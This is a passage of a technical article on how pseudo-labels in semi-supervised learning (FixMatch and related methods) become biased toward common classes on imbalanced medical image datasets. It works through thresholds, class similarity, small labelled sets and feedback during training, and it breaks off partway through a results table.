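# Biased Pseudo-Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning on Imbalanced Medical Images

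## Pseudo-labels and the class balance of medical image datasets

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. In medical imaging the task is usually classification, in which a neural network receives an image, such as a photograph of the retina, and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis or tissue type. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled image and that then serves as a training target, as if an expert had written it. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and on clinical data the errors tend to put too many images in common, easily recognised classes and too few in rare or look-alike ones. This tendency is called pseudo-label bias.

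### Why labels are scarce and images are not

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Image Segmentation* that labelling medical images takes time and a good deal of anatomical and clinical knowledge, and that rare diseases supply few cases. For example, to label one glaucoma screening dataset, de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues (2023), in *AIROGS*, tested 90 experienced ophthalmologists and optometrists and accepted only 30 as graders. Two graders judged each eye, neither knowing who the other was, and a glaucoma specialist settled their disagreements. The organisers kept testing the graders during the work, dropped anyone whose results slipped too far, and had that person's images graded again. Twenty graders remained at the end. Clinics at 500 sites had already taken the 112,732 photographs to screen for diabetic eye disease.

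Ultrasound archives have the same problem for a more mundane reason. A typical heart scan yields about 68 images from different angles. The sonographer chooses each angle deliberately, but the medical record doesn't usually include it, according to *TMED 2* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2022). The written reports do contain diagnoses, but extracting them in a form a computer can use takes substantial manual work. As a result, the collection from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, the source of these scans, has 24,964 images with a view label and 353,500 without one.

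Semi-supervised learning tries to improve a classifier by training it on the larger set of unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones. It succeeds if the classifier outperforms the labelled-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the labelled images alone. Self-supervised learning, a rival approach, first learns general image features without class labels and then fits a classifier. Both are abbreviated "SSL", as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, so readers have to check which one a title refers to.

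### From self-training to FixMatch

The idea that a classifier can supply its own training labels is about sixty years old. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces it to H. Scudder's 1965 paper on the error probability of adaptive pattern-recognition machines and to G. J. McLachlan's 1975 procedure for repeatedly reclassifying observations. In 1995 David Yarowsky trained a classifier on labelled examples, used it to label the unlabelled examples whose predictions passed a threshold, and repeated the cycle until it converged. Dong-Hyun Lee's 2013 paper brought the method to deep neural networks under the name "pseudo-label". The class with the highest predicted probability becomes the target, and the label does not record how close the next most probable class was.

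Consistency training developed alongside pseudo-labelling. It assumes that a model should give similar outputs for slightly different versions of the same image. According to *DoubleMatch* (2022), methods that combine the two had come to dominate the field by the early 2020s. FixMatch is the simplest of these and became the standard starting point. Sohn and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten everyday classes, using 250 labelled images for each method. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of about 50%, and FixMatch had about 5%.

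One FixMatch training step, with the default settings, runs as follows. The program draws 64 labelled images and seven times as many unlabelled ones, 448. It alters each labelled image lightly, flipping it left to right half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5%, and compares the model's prediction with the true label. This gives the supervised loss, the number that training tries to make small:

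$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

$B$ is the number of labelled images in the batch, $x_b$ is an image, $p_b$ is its true label, $\alpha$ is the light alteration, and $p_m$ is the model's predicted probabilities. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability for the true class.

Each unlabelled image $u_b$ goes through the model twice. The first pass uses a lightly altered copy and produces the probabilities $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$. If the highest of them reaches the confidence threshold $\tau$, set at 0.95, the corresponding class $\hat{q}_b$ becomes the pseudo-label. The second pass uses a strongly altered copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$, with randomly chosen distortions and a blanked-out patch, and the model has to reproduce the pseudo-label on it:

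$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The factor $\mu$ is 7, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss, $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, with $\lambda_u = 1$.

Suppose the model sees a lightly altered picture of a kidney cell and gives "leukocyte" a probability of 0.97, which is above the threshold. If it then gives leukocyte only 0.60 on the distorted copy, the image adds $-\ln 0.60$, about 0.51, to the sum. An image whose most probable class gets 0.80 is below the threshold and adds nothing. The formula divides the sum by all 448 images, including those that add nothing, so the unlabelled term contributes little early in training, when few predictions pass the threshold, and more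 later. Sohn and colleagues regard this as a built-in curriculum.

Training depends heavily on the difference between the two copies. When Sohn and colleagues also used strong alteration for the labelling pass, training diverged. With light alteration in both passes, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above guessing among ten classes. Raising the threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct. With one 250-label sample of CIFAR-10, the error rate was lowest at a threshold of 0.95, and small thresholds raised it by more than 1.5 percentage points.

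CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so little can be inferred about clinical data from this evidence for a threshold of 0.95. Neither loss term accounts for how common a class is, and the same threshold applies to every class. No step checks the pseudo-labels against the true labels, so a confident error enters the loss in the same way as a confident correct answer.

### Class balance and how to score it

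Class imbalance means large differences in the number of images per class. The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Classes with many images are called majority classes, and those with few are called minority classes. A class prior is the share of a dataset or population that belongs to that class; for a disease, this is the prevalence.

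Plain accuracy, the share of all images a model classifies correctly, hides failure on minority classes. Two other measures look at one class at a time. Recall is the share of a class's images that the model finds. Precision is the share of the images given that label which really belong to the class. In a two-class screening task, doctors call the recall of the disease class sensitivity and that of the healthy class specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all $C$ classes:

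$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of test images in class $c$ and $TP_c$ the number of those that the model gets right.

The glaucoma test set of Huang and colleagues has 5,400 eyes without referable glaucoma (signs that need a specialist's attention) and 600 with it, a ratio of 9:1. A model that labels every image healthy is right on 5,400 of 6,000, an accuracy of 90%. Its recall is 100% for healthy eyes and 0% for glaucoma, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as random guessing. A hypothetical model that finds 480 of the 600 glaucoma images and wrongly flags 540 healthy ones has a lower accuracy, 89%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 85%.

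Balanced accuracy also has a limitation, because it does not reflect how precision changes with disease prevalence. In the second model, 480 of 1,020 positive predictions are correct, a precision of 47%. On a dataset where only 3.2% of images show glaucoma, the model's precision falls to about 21%, while both recalls, and therefore balanced accuracy, stay the same. It therefore helps to report several measures together. For skin lesions, *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning* (2026) reports precision, sensitivity and the full confusion matrix alongside balanced accuracy.

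All of these measures also apply to pseudo-labels. For instance, the recall of glaucoma pseudo-labels is the share of unlabelled glaucoma images that enter training with a glaucoma pseudo-label. A glaucoma image that never passes the confidence threshold counts as a miss.

### The datasets

Six public collections supply most of the medical evidence on pseudo-label bias.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Largest class to smallest |
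|---|---|---|---|
| TissueMNIST | 236,386 kidney cells | 8 | 9:1 |
| PathMNIST | 107,180 patches of colorectal tissue | 9 | 1.6:1 |
| DermaMNIST | 10,015 skin lesion photographs | 7 | 58:1 |
| AIROGS | 101,442 retinal photographs (public part) | 2 | 30:1 |
| TMED-2 | 24,964 labelled and 353,500 unlabelled heart ultrasound images | 4 views, plus "other" | 2.9:1 among the four views in one labelled training set; unknown in the unlabelled set |
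| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 14 findings, often several per image | findings present in 56.4% down to 1.3% of studies |

The first three datasets belong to MedMNIST, a standardised collection that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) present in *MedMNIST v2*. They shrank every image to 28 by 28 pixels, which reduces the computation that experiments need but removes detail that a pathologist would want. TissueMNIST shows single cells from the human kidney cortex, taken from three tissue specimens. Its largest class covers the collecting duct and connecting tubule, and its smallest covers the endothelial cells of the glomerulus, the kidney's filter. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the unlabelled set has 52,947 images of the largest class and 5,851 of the smallest, while the labelled training set of 400 images has 128 and 15. PathMNIST is close to balanced. Its test images come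 from a different clinical centre than its training images, so a low test score can reflect the change of centre as well as bad pseudo-labels.

DermaMNIST is far more skewed. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes its source, a collection with 6,705 images of ordinary moles, 1,113 of melanomas and 115 of dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin nodules. Pathology confirmed about 53% of the diagnoses; the others rest on follow-up, expert consensus or a microscope examination of the living skin. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for testing, so the test set has only about 23 images of dermatofibromas. Classifying one of them differently changes the recall for that class by more than four percentage points, so small gains on the rarest class mean little. Several photographs can also show the same lesion, and a careless split can put some in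 the training data and others in the test data.

In AIROGS, 3,270 of the 101,442 public images (3.2%) show referable glaucoma. Huang and colleagues drew labelled sets in which 10% of the images do. Their training, validation and test sets contain 720 glaucoma images, which leaves about 2,550 among the 94,242 unlabelled images, or roughly 2.7%. Glaucoma is therefore nearly four times as common in the labelled images as in those awaiting pseudo-labels, and a correction that takes its class prior from the labelled set would overestimate its prevalence in the unlabelled set.

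TMED-2, the Tufts heart ultrasound collection, is the least artificial of the six datasets. Most experiments create an unlabelled set by hiding existing labels, but the unlabelled images in TMED-2 have no labels to hide. Tufts University's *Project Overview* describes them as what the medical record holds directly after a scan, with a label distribution that nobody knows in advance. The main task is to recognise four standard views of the heart, but at least nine are possible, so many unlabelled images belong to none of the four classes.

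CheXpert differs in structure because one X-ray can show fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker together. A model has to make fourteen yes-or-no predictions, each with its own class imbalance. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports support devices such as tubes and pacemakers in 56.4% of the training studies and pneumonia in 2.4%. The class sizes do not add up to the number of images, and a single imbalance ratio gives little information about the dataset.

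### Random noise and pseudo-label bias

Pseudo-labels can contain errors without being biased against one class. Suppose a model labels 1,000 retinal photographs, 100 of which show glaucoma, and gets 50 wrong. If the errors are random and occur at the same 5% rate in both classes, 45 healthy eyes are labelled "glaucoma" and 5 glaucoma eyes are labelled "healthy". The rare class then has 140 pseudo-labels, 40 more than its true count. If instead all 50 errors are glaucoma eyes labelled "healthy", the rare class has only 50. Overall accuracy is 95% in both cases, but recall for glaucoma is 95% in the first and 50% in the second. Precision is misleading here because it is higher for the biased glaucoma pseudo-labels (100%) than for those with random errors (68%).

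The two kinds of error also affect training differently. The 45 healthy eyes with random wrong labels have nothing in common, so the model learns little from them, and correct labels on similar eyes outweigh them. The 50 missed glaucoma eyes probably share a feature, such as early damage. If so, each one trains the model to label similar eyes as healthy, and a larger unlabelled set only adds more such images.

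Pseudo-labels can be biased even when all classes are the same size, so this bias is a separate problem from class imbalance, although a dataset can easily have both. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class and equally large classes in both the labelled and unlabelled sets. The pseudo-labels were still heavily skewed, and the errors tended to fall between particular similar classes, with ships often misclassified as planes.

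Labels from people and reports can also be biased. Irvin and colleagues obtained the CheXpert training labels with a rule-based program that reads radiologists' reports and marks doubtful wording as "uncertain". For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, uncertain labels outnumber positive ones almost two to one. Errors in such labels may well be systematic, but they don't change while the model trains. In FixMatch, the model generates new pseudo-labels at every training step, so bias in the model carries over into its next targets.

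When researchers hide known labels, as in TissueMNIST, they can compare the pseudo-labels with those labels class by class and measure the bias directly. They cannot do this for the unlabelled part of TMED-2 or for a real hospital archive, which have no known labels to compare against. In those cases, they can detect the bias only later, from the trained model's errors on labelled test images.

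## Why pseudo-label errors fall mostly on rare and look-alike classes

Pseudo-labels can be biased before the model has trained on any of them. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that a classifier biased toward majority classes passes this bias on to its pseudo-labels. This is correct, but errors also arise because some classes look alike, a class may have only a handful of labelled images, and many diagnoses have no clear gap between them. Making all classes the same size would remove the effect of prevalence but not these other three causes.

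### Prevalence and the confidence threshold

Suppose that one image in ten shows a disease, as in the labelled glaucoma images of Huang and colleagues, who consider this ratio representative of many screening tasks. For an image $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease ($D$) against health ($H$):

$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(H \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid D)}{p(x \mid H)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

The last factor, the prior odds, is 1/9. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an image like $x$ is among diseased cases than among healthy ones. A confidence threshold of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a disease label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19 × 9 = 171. A healthy label needs the inverse ratio to be at least 19/9, or about 2.1, so the evidence for disease has to be 81 times as strong as the evidence for health.

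A neural network learns the prior during training without calculating these factors separately. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual share of each class among images that look like $x$. If the training set has nine healthy images for every diseased one, those shares are skewed towards the healthy class.

To see how many labels this costs, let a single number summarise each image, such as a score for visible damage. Among healthy images the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; among diseased images the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is the same. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$. It reaches 171 at a score of 3.57, so only images above that get a disease label, while every image below 0.63 gets a healthy one. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities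 match the observed frequencies. For 9,000 healthy and 1,000 diseased unlabelled images, the expected result is:

| True class | Labelled healthy | Labelled diseased | No pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 healthy | 6,610 | 2 | 2,388 |
| 1,000 diseased | 85 | 58 | 857 |

Accepted healthy labels outnumber accepted disease labels by about 112 to 1, although the true ratio of healthy to diseased images is 9 to 1. The disease labels have a precision of 97% but a recall of only 6%. Checking a sample of the accepted labels would reveal few errors, because 99% of the healthy labels are also correct. However, more diseased images enter training labelled as healthy (85) than as diseased (58), and most don't enter at all.

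The skew appears when the program turns the classifier's probabilities into labels. Averaged over all 10,000 images, the probabilities give the correct disease prevalence of exactly 10%. But if the program took the more probable class for every image, it would assign 622 disease labels instead of 1,000, a ratio of about 15:1. The threshold increases the skew further, and a stricter threshold makes it worse. At 0.99, only 8 diseased images get the correct label and the ratio is about 456:1.

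FixMatch shows the same pattern on real photographs. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) trained it on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, with labels for 10% of the images. Recall was 98.5% and 99.7% for the two largest classes but 8.4% for the smallest, whose precision was nevertheless 97.7%. The paper reports similar results with other semi-supervised methods and cites earlier work that found the same in fully supervised learning, so the pattern doesn't depend on pseudo-labels. The precision was measured on a test set with equally large classes, where it amounts to about 84 correct labels and 2 wrong ones. Among the unlabelled images, where the smallest class was far rarer, the same rate of false alarms would have meant lower precision.

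Lee and Kim (2024), in *CDMAD*, isolated the effect of class sizes by giving a plain white image to trained FixMatch classifiers. Such an image presumably contains no feature of any class, so an unbiased classifier should return nearly equal probabilities. Classifiers trained on classes of equal size did so, but those trained on labelled images with a 100:1 imbalance returned very uneven probabilities, even when the unlabelled images were balanced.

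The two-class example also has no skew when each class has 5,000 images. Both labels then require a likelihood ratio of 19, and the classifier labels about 1,592 images of each class correctly and 34 wrongly.

### Classes that look alike

Real classes are rarely that symmetrical. Wang and colleagues found that the skew on balanced CIFAR-10 data was greatest early in training and never went away. They attribute much of it to similarity between classes, because the errors in some classes were mostly confusions with one or two others.

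Wang and colleagues found further support in CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. They applied it to 1.3 million images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold made the predictions more precise but also more skewed, and at a threshold of 0.95 more than 60 classes had no predictions left.

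Wang and colleagues found that the ten classes CLIP predicted least often were very close to other classes in its internal features, while the ten it predicted most often were not. They measured this by averaging the features over each class's images and comparing each average with those of the nine most similar classes.

This is a correlation across just 20 of 1,000 classes. Unequal class frequencies may also account for part of the skew, because CLIP's training data was balanced only approximately, and across search queries rather than ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 result avoids this problem, but with only four labelled images per class, an unlucky choice of images could also have contributed to it.

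Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier and equal class sizes, a confidence threshold can leave look-alike classes with few or no pseudo-labels. For example, three equally common tissue types, A, B and C, might differ in one measurement, with means of −5, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 each. Type A is far from the other two, so 97% of its images get a correct pseudo-label. Fewer than 1% of type C images do, because most of them could also be type B. Type B lies between the other two and gets no pseudo-labels, because its probability never rises above about 0.89. Something similar may explain the 60 or so empty ImageNet classes.

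TissueMNIST's smallest class, the endothelial cells of the glomerulus, probably also resembles another class, the endothelial cells of the surrounding tissue, which is 2.6 times as common. If an image could belong only to one of these two classes, a glomerular label would need a likelihood ratio of about 50, and the other label a ratio of about 7. The more alike the cells look in a 28-by-28-pixel image, the fewer images reach a ratio of 50. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the skew is more severe when the unlabelled data are imbalanced, and that the model then tends to assign images of rare classes to common ones.

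### Fifteen labelled images and an overconfident classifier

The calculations above assume that the classifier has learned the true distribution of every class. That is unrealistic for the glomerular endothelial cells in TissueMNIST, where 15 labelled images have to represent 5,851 unlabelled ones. Huang and colleagues chose the labelled images at random from the natural class distribution because a hospital could afford to collect labels this way, but random sampling gives the rarest class the fewest labels.

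Suppose one in ten cells of a class looks unusual. The probability that 15 labelled images include none of these cells is $0.9^{15}$, or 21%. For the largest class, which has 128 labelled images, it is about one in 700,000. If the labelled set lacks the unusual cells by chance, the classifier will probably assign most of them to whichever class they resemble most, repeating the same error across hundreds of unlabelled images.

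Small samples can also misrepresent the typical case. In the two-class example, the average score of 15 diseased images typically differs from the true mean by about 0.26. If the labelled cases are more severe than average by that amount, and the classifier has learned everything else correctly, it labels about 115 diseased images as healthy instead of 85. If they are milder by the same amount, it mislabels about 60. The direction of the error varies between labelled sets but is fixed once the researcher has chosen one. Giving every class the same number of labels removes the rare class's disadvantage, but each class can still get a poor sample.

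Few labels also make overconfidence more likely. The loss on a labelled image keeps falling until the predicted probability of the correct class reaches 1, and a large network can get close to that on a few hundred images while being much less reliable on new ones. Training on pseudo-labels makes overconfidence worse. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) tested three methods on CIFAR-100, a photograph benchmark with 100 classes, and found that all three were more accurate than the labelled-only baseline but less well calibrated. They also compared logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. For images of one class in STL-10, another photograph benchmark, the highest logits for wrong classes were about 7.5 in the baseline and nearly 12.5 after training with pseudo-labels.

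Their explanation starts from the two copies of each image that FixMatch uses. In more than 80% of the unlabelled images that entered training, after some iterations, the model predicted the same class for the lightly and the strongly altered copy. For these images, the loss is simply

$$-\ln \max_k p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ on the strongly altered copy. The true class doesn't appear in this formula, which is known as the min-entropy, and the loss falls whenever the model becomes more confident in its current answer. The pressure is strong even on uncertain predictions. In a two-class problem with a probability of 0.55, the slope of the min-entropy is about 1.8, compared with 0.2 for ordinary (Shannon) entropy. FixMatch's threshold limits this effect, because the model must already be confident about the lightly altered copy. But if that first prediction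 is wrong, training makes the model surer of the error.

Overconfidence lets more wrong labels pass the threshold, but the other causes determine which classes those errors affect. Suppose the classifier in the two-class example doubles all its log-odds, so that a stated probability of 0.95 corresponds to a true probability of 0.81. Correct disease labels rise from 58 to 202, and diseased images labelled healthy rise from 85 to 262, but the ratio of healthy to disease labels falls from 112:1 to 38:1.

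### Diagnoses without a gap between them

Semi-supervised learning usually relies on the cluster assumption. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes this as the assumption that similar images tend to have the same label and form dense groups, with few images in between. The paper explains that these sparse regions are good places for the boundary between classes, and that a large unlabelled set can show where they are. If the assumption holds, a confident prediction is probably correct, according to *Not-so-supervised* (2018), a survey of medical image analysis.

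The two-class example violates this assumption. A histogram of all 10,000 scores has a single peak near 0 and falls steadily to the right, with no dip between healthy and diseased images. A method that places the boundary where scores are sparse would move it to the right, past most of the diseased images, and label them healthy. Equal class sizes wouldn't create a dip either, because the two means are too close together, but nothing would then bias the method towards either class.

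Class overlap can mislead a pseudo-labelling method even when labels are plentiful. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, drew points from two slightly overlapping uniform distributions. A network trained only on the labelled points learned the correct class probabilities in the overlap, but with pseudo-labels it underestimated the probability of one class there. Schmutz and colleagues explain that the method always picks the same class in the overlap, so the other class loses all its points there. They consider the cluster assumption unlikely to hold for the five smallest two-dimensional MedMNIST datasets, though they don't test it directly. In their DermaMNIST experiment, the majority class was over-represented among the pseudo-labels.

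Some diagnoses divide a continuous scale into grades. Plus disease, an abnormal widening and twisting of the retinal blood vessels in premature infants, is one of the main signs that an infant needs treatment. According to *SmartPlus*, experts disagree about it mainly because they draw the line at different levels of abnormality. *Does field of view matter* describes a continuous range from normal vessels through "pre-plus" to plus disease, and its graders divided plus disease into three grades. Such a scale gives no reason to expect few images near the line between two grades. Like tissue type B above, pre-plus disease also has a neighbouring class on each side.

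Castro and colleagues argue that whether unlabelled images help also depends on where the labels come from. A biopsy result reflects a disease that also causes the visible changes in the skin, so different diseases may well produce separate groups of images. A label such as "suspicious", which a doctor assigns by looking at the image, reflects that doctor's rule, and more unlabelled images don't help a model learn where the doctor draws the line. By this reasoning, biopsy-confirmed skin lesions are better candidates for semi-supervised learning than the AIROGS glaucoma labels, which graders assigned from photographs. This is a conjecture, and in 2020 Castro and colleagues knew of no systematic test of it in medical imaging. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because an experienced reader's labels may agree almost perfectly with biopsy. Unlabelled images can still help when labels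 are assigned from the image, for example by making an imperfect model more stable.

Whether images form clusters also depends on how a program measures similarity. *Consistency Regularisation in Varying Contexts and Feature Perturbations for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared two measures on microscope images of tissue. The boundaries between classes didn't follow the sparse regions in the raw colours, but followed them much better in the features of a trained network. This is encouraging but partly to be expected, since the network had already learned to separate those classes.

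Clear clusters can also correspond to the medical centre instead of the cancer type. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue slides so that other classifiers can use their features. The test used 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five centres. In nine of the ten models, the 50 patches most similar to each patch shared its centre more often than its cancer type. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

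The medical centre a patch came from also influenced the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the labels of its nearest neighbours and examined the patches assigned the wrong cancer type. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbour of the wrong type came from the same centre as the patch in more than 95% of these cases, compared with about 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

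Later work has found the same problem in more models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues in which none of 20 models was fully robust to differences between centres. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for centre effects did not eliminate the loss of performance, even in combination. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public slide collections, stands for one combination of institution and cancer type. A model that recognises the site can therefore infer the cancer type without learning what the disease looks like.

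De Jong and colleagues didn't use pseudo-labels, but their results suggest how cases of a rare cancer could get the wrong ones. Suppose the few labelled slides of the rare cancer all come from one hospital. A second hospital has labelled slides of common cancers only, but its unlabelled archive includes some cases of the rare cancer. In the model's features, these cases may lie closest to the second hospital's common cancers, and the classifier would then pseudo-label them as common cancers.

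## How pseudo-label errors grow during training

The classifier in that example would then train on its own wrong labels for the cancer slides. In FixMatch, every training step changes the weights that produce the next pseudo-labels. Older self-training methods repeat the same loop in rounds, training for a long time before they label the images again. A model's tendency to reinforce its own errors by training on its own predictions is called confirmation bias.

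### A second round of the two-class example

The first round of the two-class example produced 6,695 healthy labels and 60 disease labels. If the next training set combines these with 100 expert-labelled images, 90 healthy and 10 diseased, it will have 6,785 healthy labels and 70 disease labels, a ratio of about 97:1.

If the classifier adopts this ratio as its new class prior, a disease label needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 97, or about 1,840, instead of 171. A healthy label no longer needs any evidence of health. An image can be up to five times as typical of disease as of health and still get one. For the 1,000 diseased images, the expected results are:

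| Round | Healthy-to-diseased ratio the classifier assumes | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | No pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:1 | 58 | 85 | 857 |
| 2 | 97:1 | 3 | 426 | 571 |
| 3 | about 710:1 | 0 | 792 | 208 |

After the third round the numbers change little. The ten expert disease labels stay in the training set and keep the ratio from rising much above 1,000:1, and the number of diseased images labeled healthy levels off at about 840. These errors are hard to see in the overall figures because so many images are healthy. In the second round, more than 95% of accepted pseudo-labels are still correct.

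The calculation gives expert-labelled and model-labelled images equal weight. It also lets only the class prior change and assumes that the classifier's model of how healthy and diseased images look stays exact. In a real network, that model would get worse too. The accepted images all have scores below 0.63 or above 3.57, so apart from the 100 expert-labelled images, the network would train on no images with scores between those values, where 86% of the diseased images lie.

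Equal weighting makes the collapse much faster than in FixMatch, which averages the loss on labelled images separately. In the example, the labelled loss contributes 0.9 to the healthy class and 0.1 to the diseased class. The pseudo-labels add only 0.67 and 0.006, because FixMatch divides by all unlabelled images, including the rejected ones. The combined ratio is about 15:1 instead of 97:1, and the next round gives 34 diseased images the correct label and 130 a healthy one. Further rounds bring the ratio to about 16:1. It could not exceed 19:1 even if every unlabelled image were labelled healthy. The separate labelled loss prevents a complete collapse, but the number of correct disease labels still falls by almost half, from 58 to 32.

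### Drift without any wrong labels

A model's class balance can also drift when no single label is wrong. Wang, Yin and Li (2024), in *Towards the Mitigation of Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias more narrowly, as the gap between a model's average predicted class probabilities and the true class distribution. They suspected that random variation between batches contributes to this gap, and tested the idea in a simulation with no images at all. The "model" is a single number $\theta$, which sets the probabilities of two classes:

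$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

At each step, the program draws $n$ samples from this distribution, calculates each class's share of them, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring the distribution closer to those shares. The true distribution is 50:50. Wang, Yin and Li ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 steps for each starting value of $p_1$ between 0.05 and 0.95, and counted how often the model moved further from the true distribution. This happened more often with small batches and with a skewed start. The probabilities in their graph range from roughly 50% to 70%.

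The update rule explains both results. If each adjustment is one gradient step of size $\eta$, it works out as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\tilde p_2 - p_2)$$

where $\tilde p_2$ is the share of class 2 in the batch. On average $\tilde p_2$ equals $p_2$, so the average change is zero. Nothing pushes the model away from the truth, but nothing pulls it back either, because the true distribution doesn't appear in the rule. The individual steps are lopsided, however. If class 2 has a probability of 0.95 and the batch is a single sample, 95% of the steps increase $\theta$ by $0.05\eta$ and the other 5% reduce it by $0.95\eta$. Most steps make the skew slightly worse, and a few make it much better. In a large batch, increases and decreases are about equally common.

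FixMatch draws 448 unlabelled images per step, more than the largest simulated batch of 256, so this effect is probably weaker in FixMatch than the effect of the threshold. But the effective sample is far smaller for a rare class. In the first round of the two-class example, a batch of 448 images would contain fewer than three accepted disease labels on average, and about 7% of batches would contain none. Researchers may also have to use small batches when medical images are large, because a graphics card can hold only a few at once.

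### How one update affects other images

The simulation has no images, so it can't show how an error on one image affects the predictions for others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, derived a formula for this. Suppose FixMatch takes one training step on a labelled image $x_b$ and an unlabelled image $u_b$. For small steps, the prediction for a third image $x_o$ changes by approximately

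$$\Delta \log \pi^t(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{T}^t(x_o)\Big[\mathcal{K}^t\big(x_o, \alpha(x_b)\big)\,\mathcal{G}^t_{\text{sup}} + \mathcal{K}^t\big(x_o, \mathcal{A}(u_b)\big)\,\mathcal{G}^t_{\text{con}}\Big]$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the model's predicted probability at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The error signal $\mathcal{G}$ is the predicted probabilities minus the target. It has one version for the true label and one for the pseudo-label. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change made for one image carries over to another, and is usually large for images the network treats as similar. $\mathcal{T}$ converts changes in the logits into changes in the log-probabilities, accounting for the fact that a gain for one class is a loss for the others.

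In the earlier kidney-cell example, the model gave "leukocyte" a probability of 0.60 on the distorted copy. The error signal for that class is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, so the step raises the leukocyte logit. The step also moves similar cells towards "leukocyte" through $\mathcal{K}$. If the pseudo-label is wrong, some of these cells may then pass the threshold with the same wrong label. The labelled term corrects very little of this once the network has fitted its few labelled images almost perfectly, because $\mathcal{G}_{\text{sup}}$ is then close to zero.

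Cheng and colleagues illustrated the formula with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on a labelled 0 and an unlabelled 0, and tracked its prediction for a test image of a 4. When class sizes were equal, the probability of 4 rose and that of 9 fell with correct pseudo-labels, while the probability of 4 fell and that of 7 rose with incorrect ones. When the classes were imbalanced, the network's predictions shifted toward 0, the majority class, whether or not the pseudo-labels were correct.

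This suggests that correcting individual pseudo-labels is not enough when the labelled images are imbalanced, because the classifier keeps learning its bias from them. The experiment follows only one combination of digits, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. Cheng and colleagues also found that FixMatch's bias toward common classes, measured on a blank image, grew during training on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

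### Growing certainty about wrong answers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked the confidence of a model's wrong predictions during training on CIFAR-10. After each pass through the data, they took all the images that the model misclassified and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from uniform. With plain pseudo-labelling, this confidence rose sharply.

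They then tested two remedies. One was to guarantee at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The other was mixup, which blends two training images and combines their labels in the same proportions, so that the model rarely trains on a target of complete certainty. The validation error rates were:

| Training method | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
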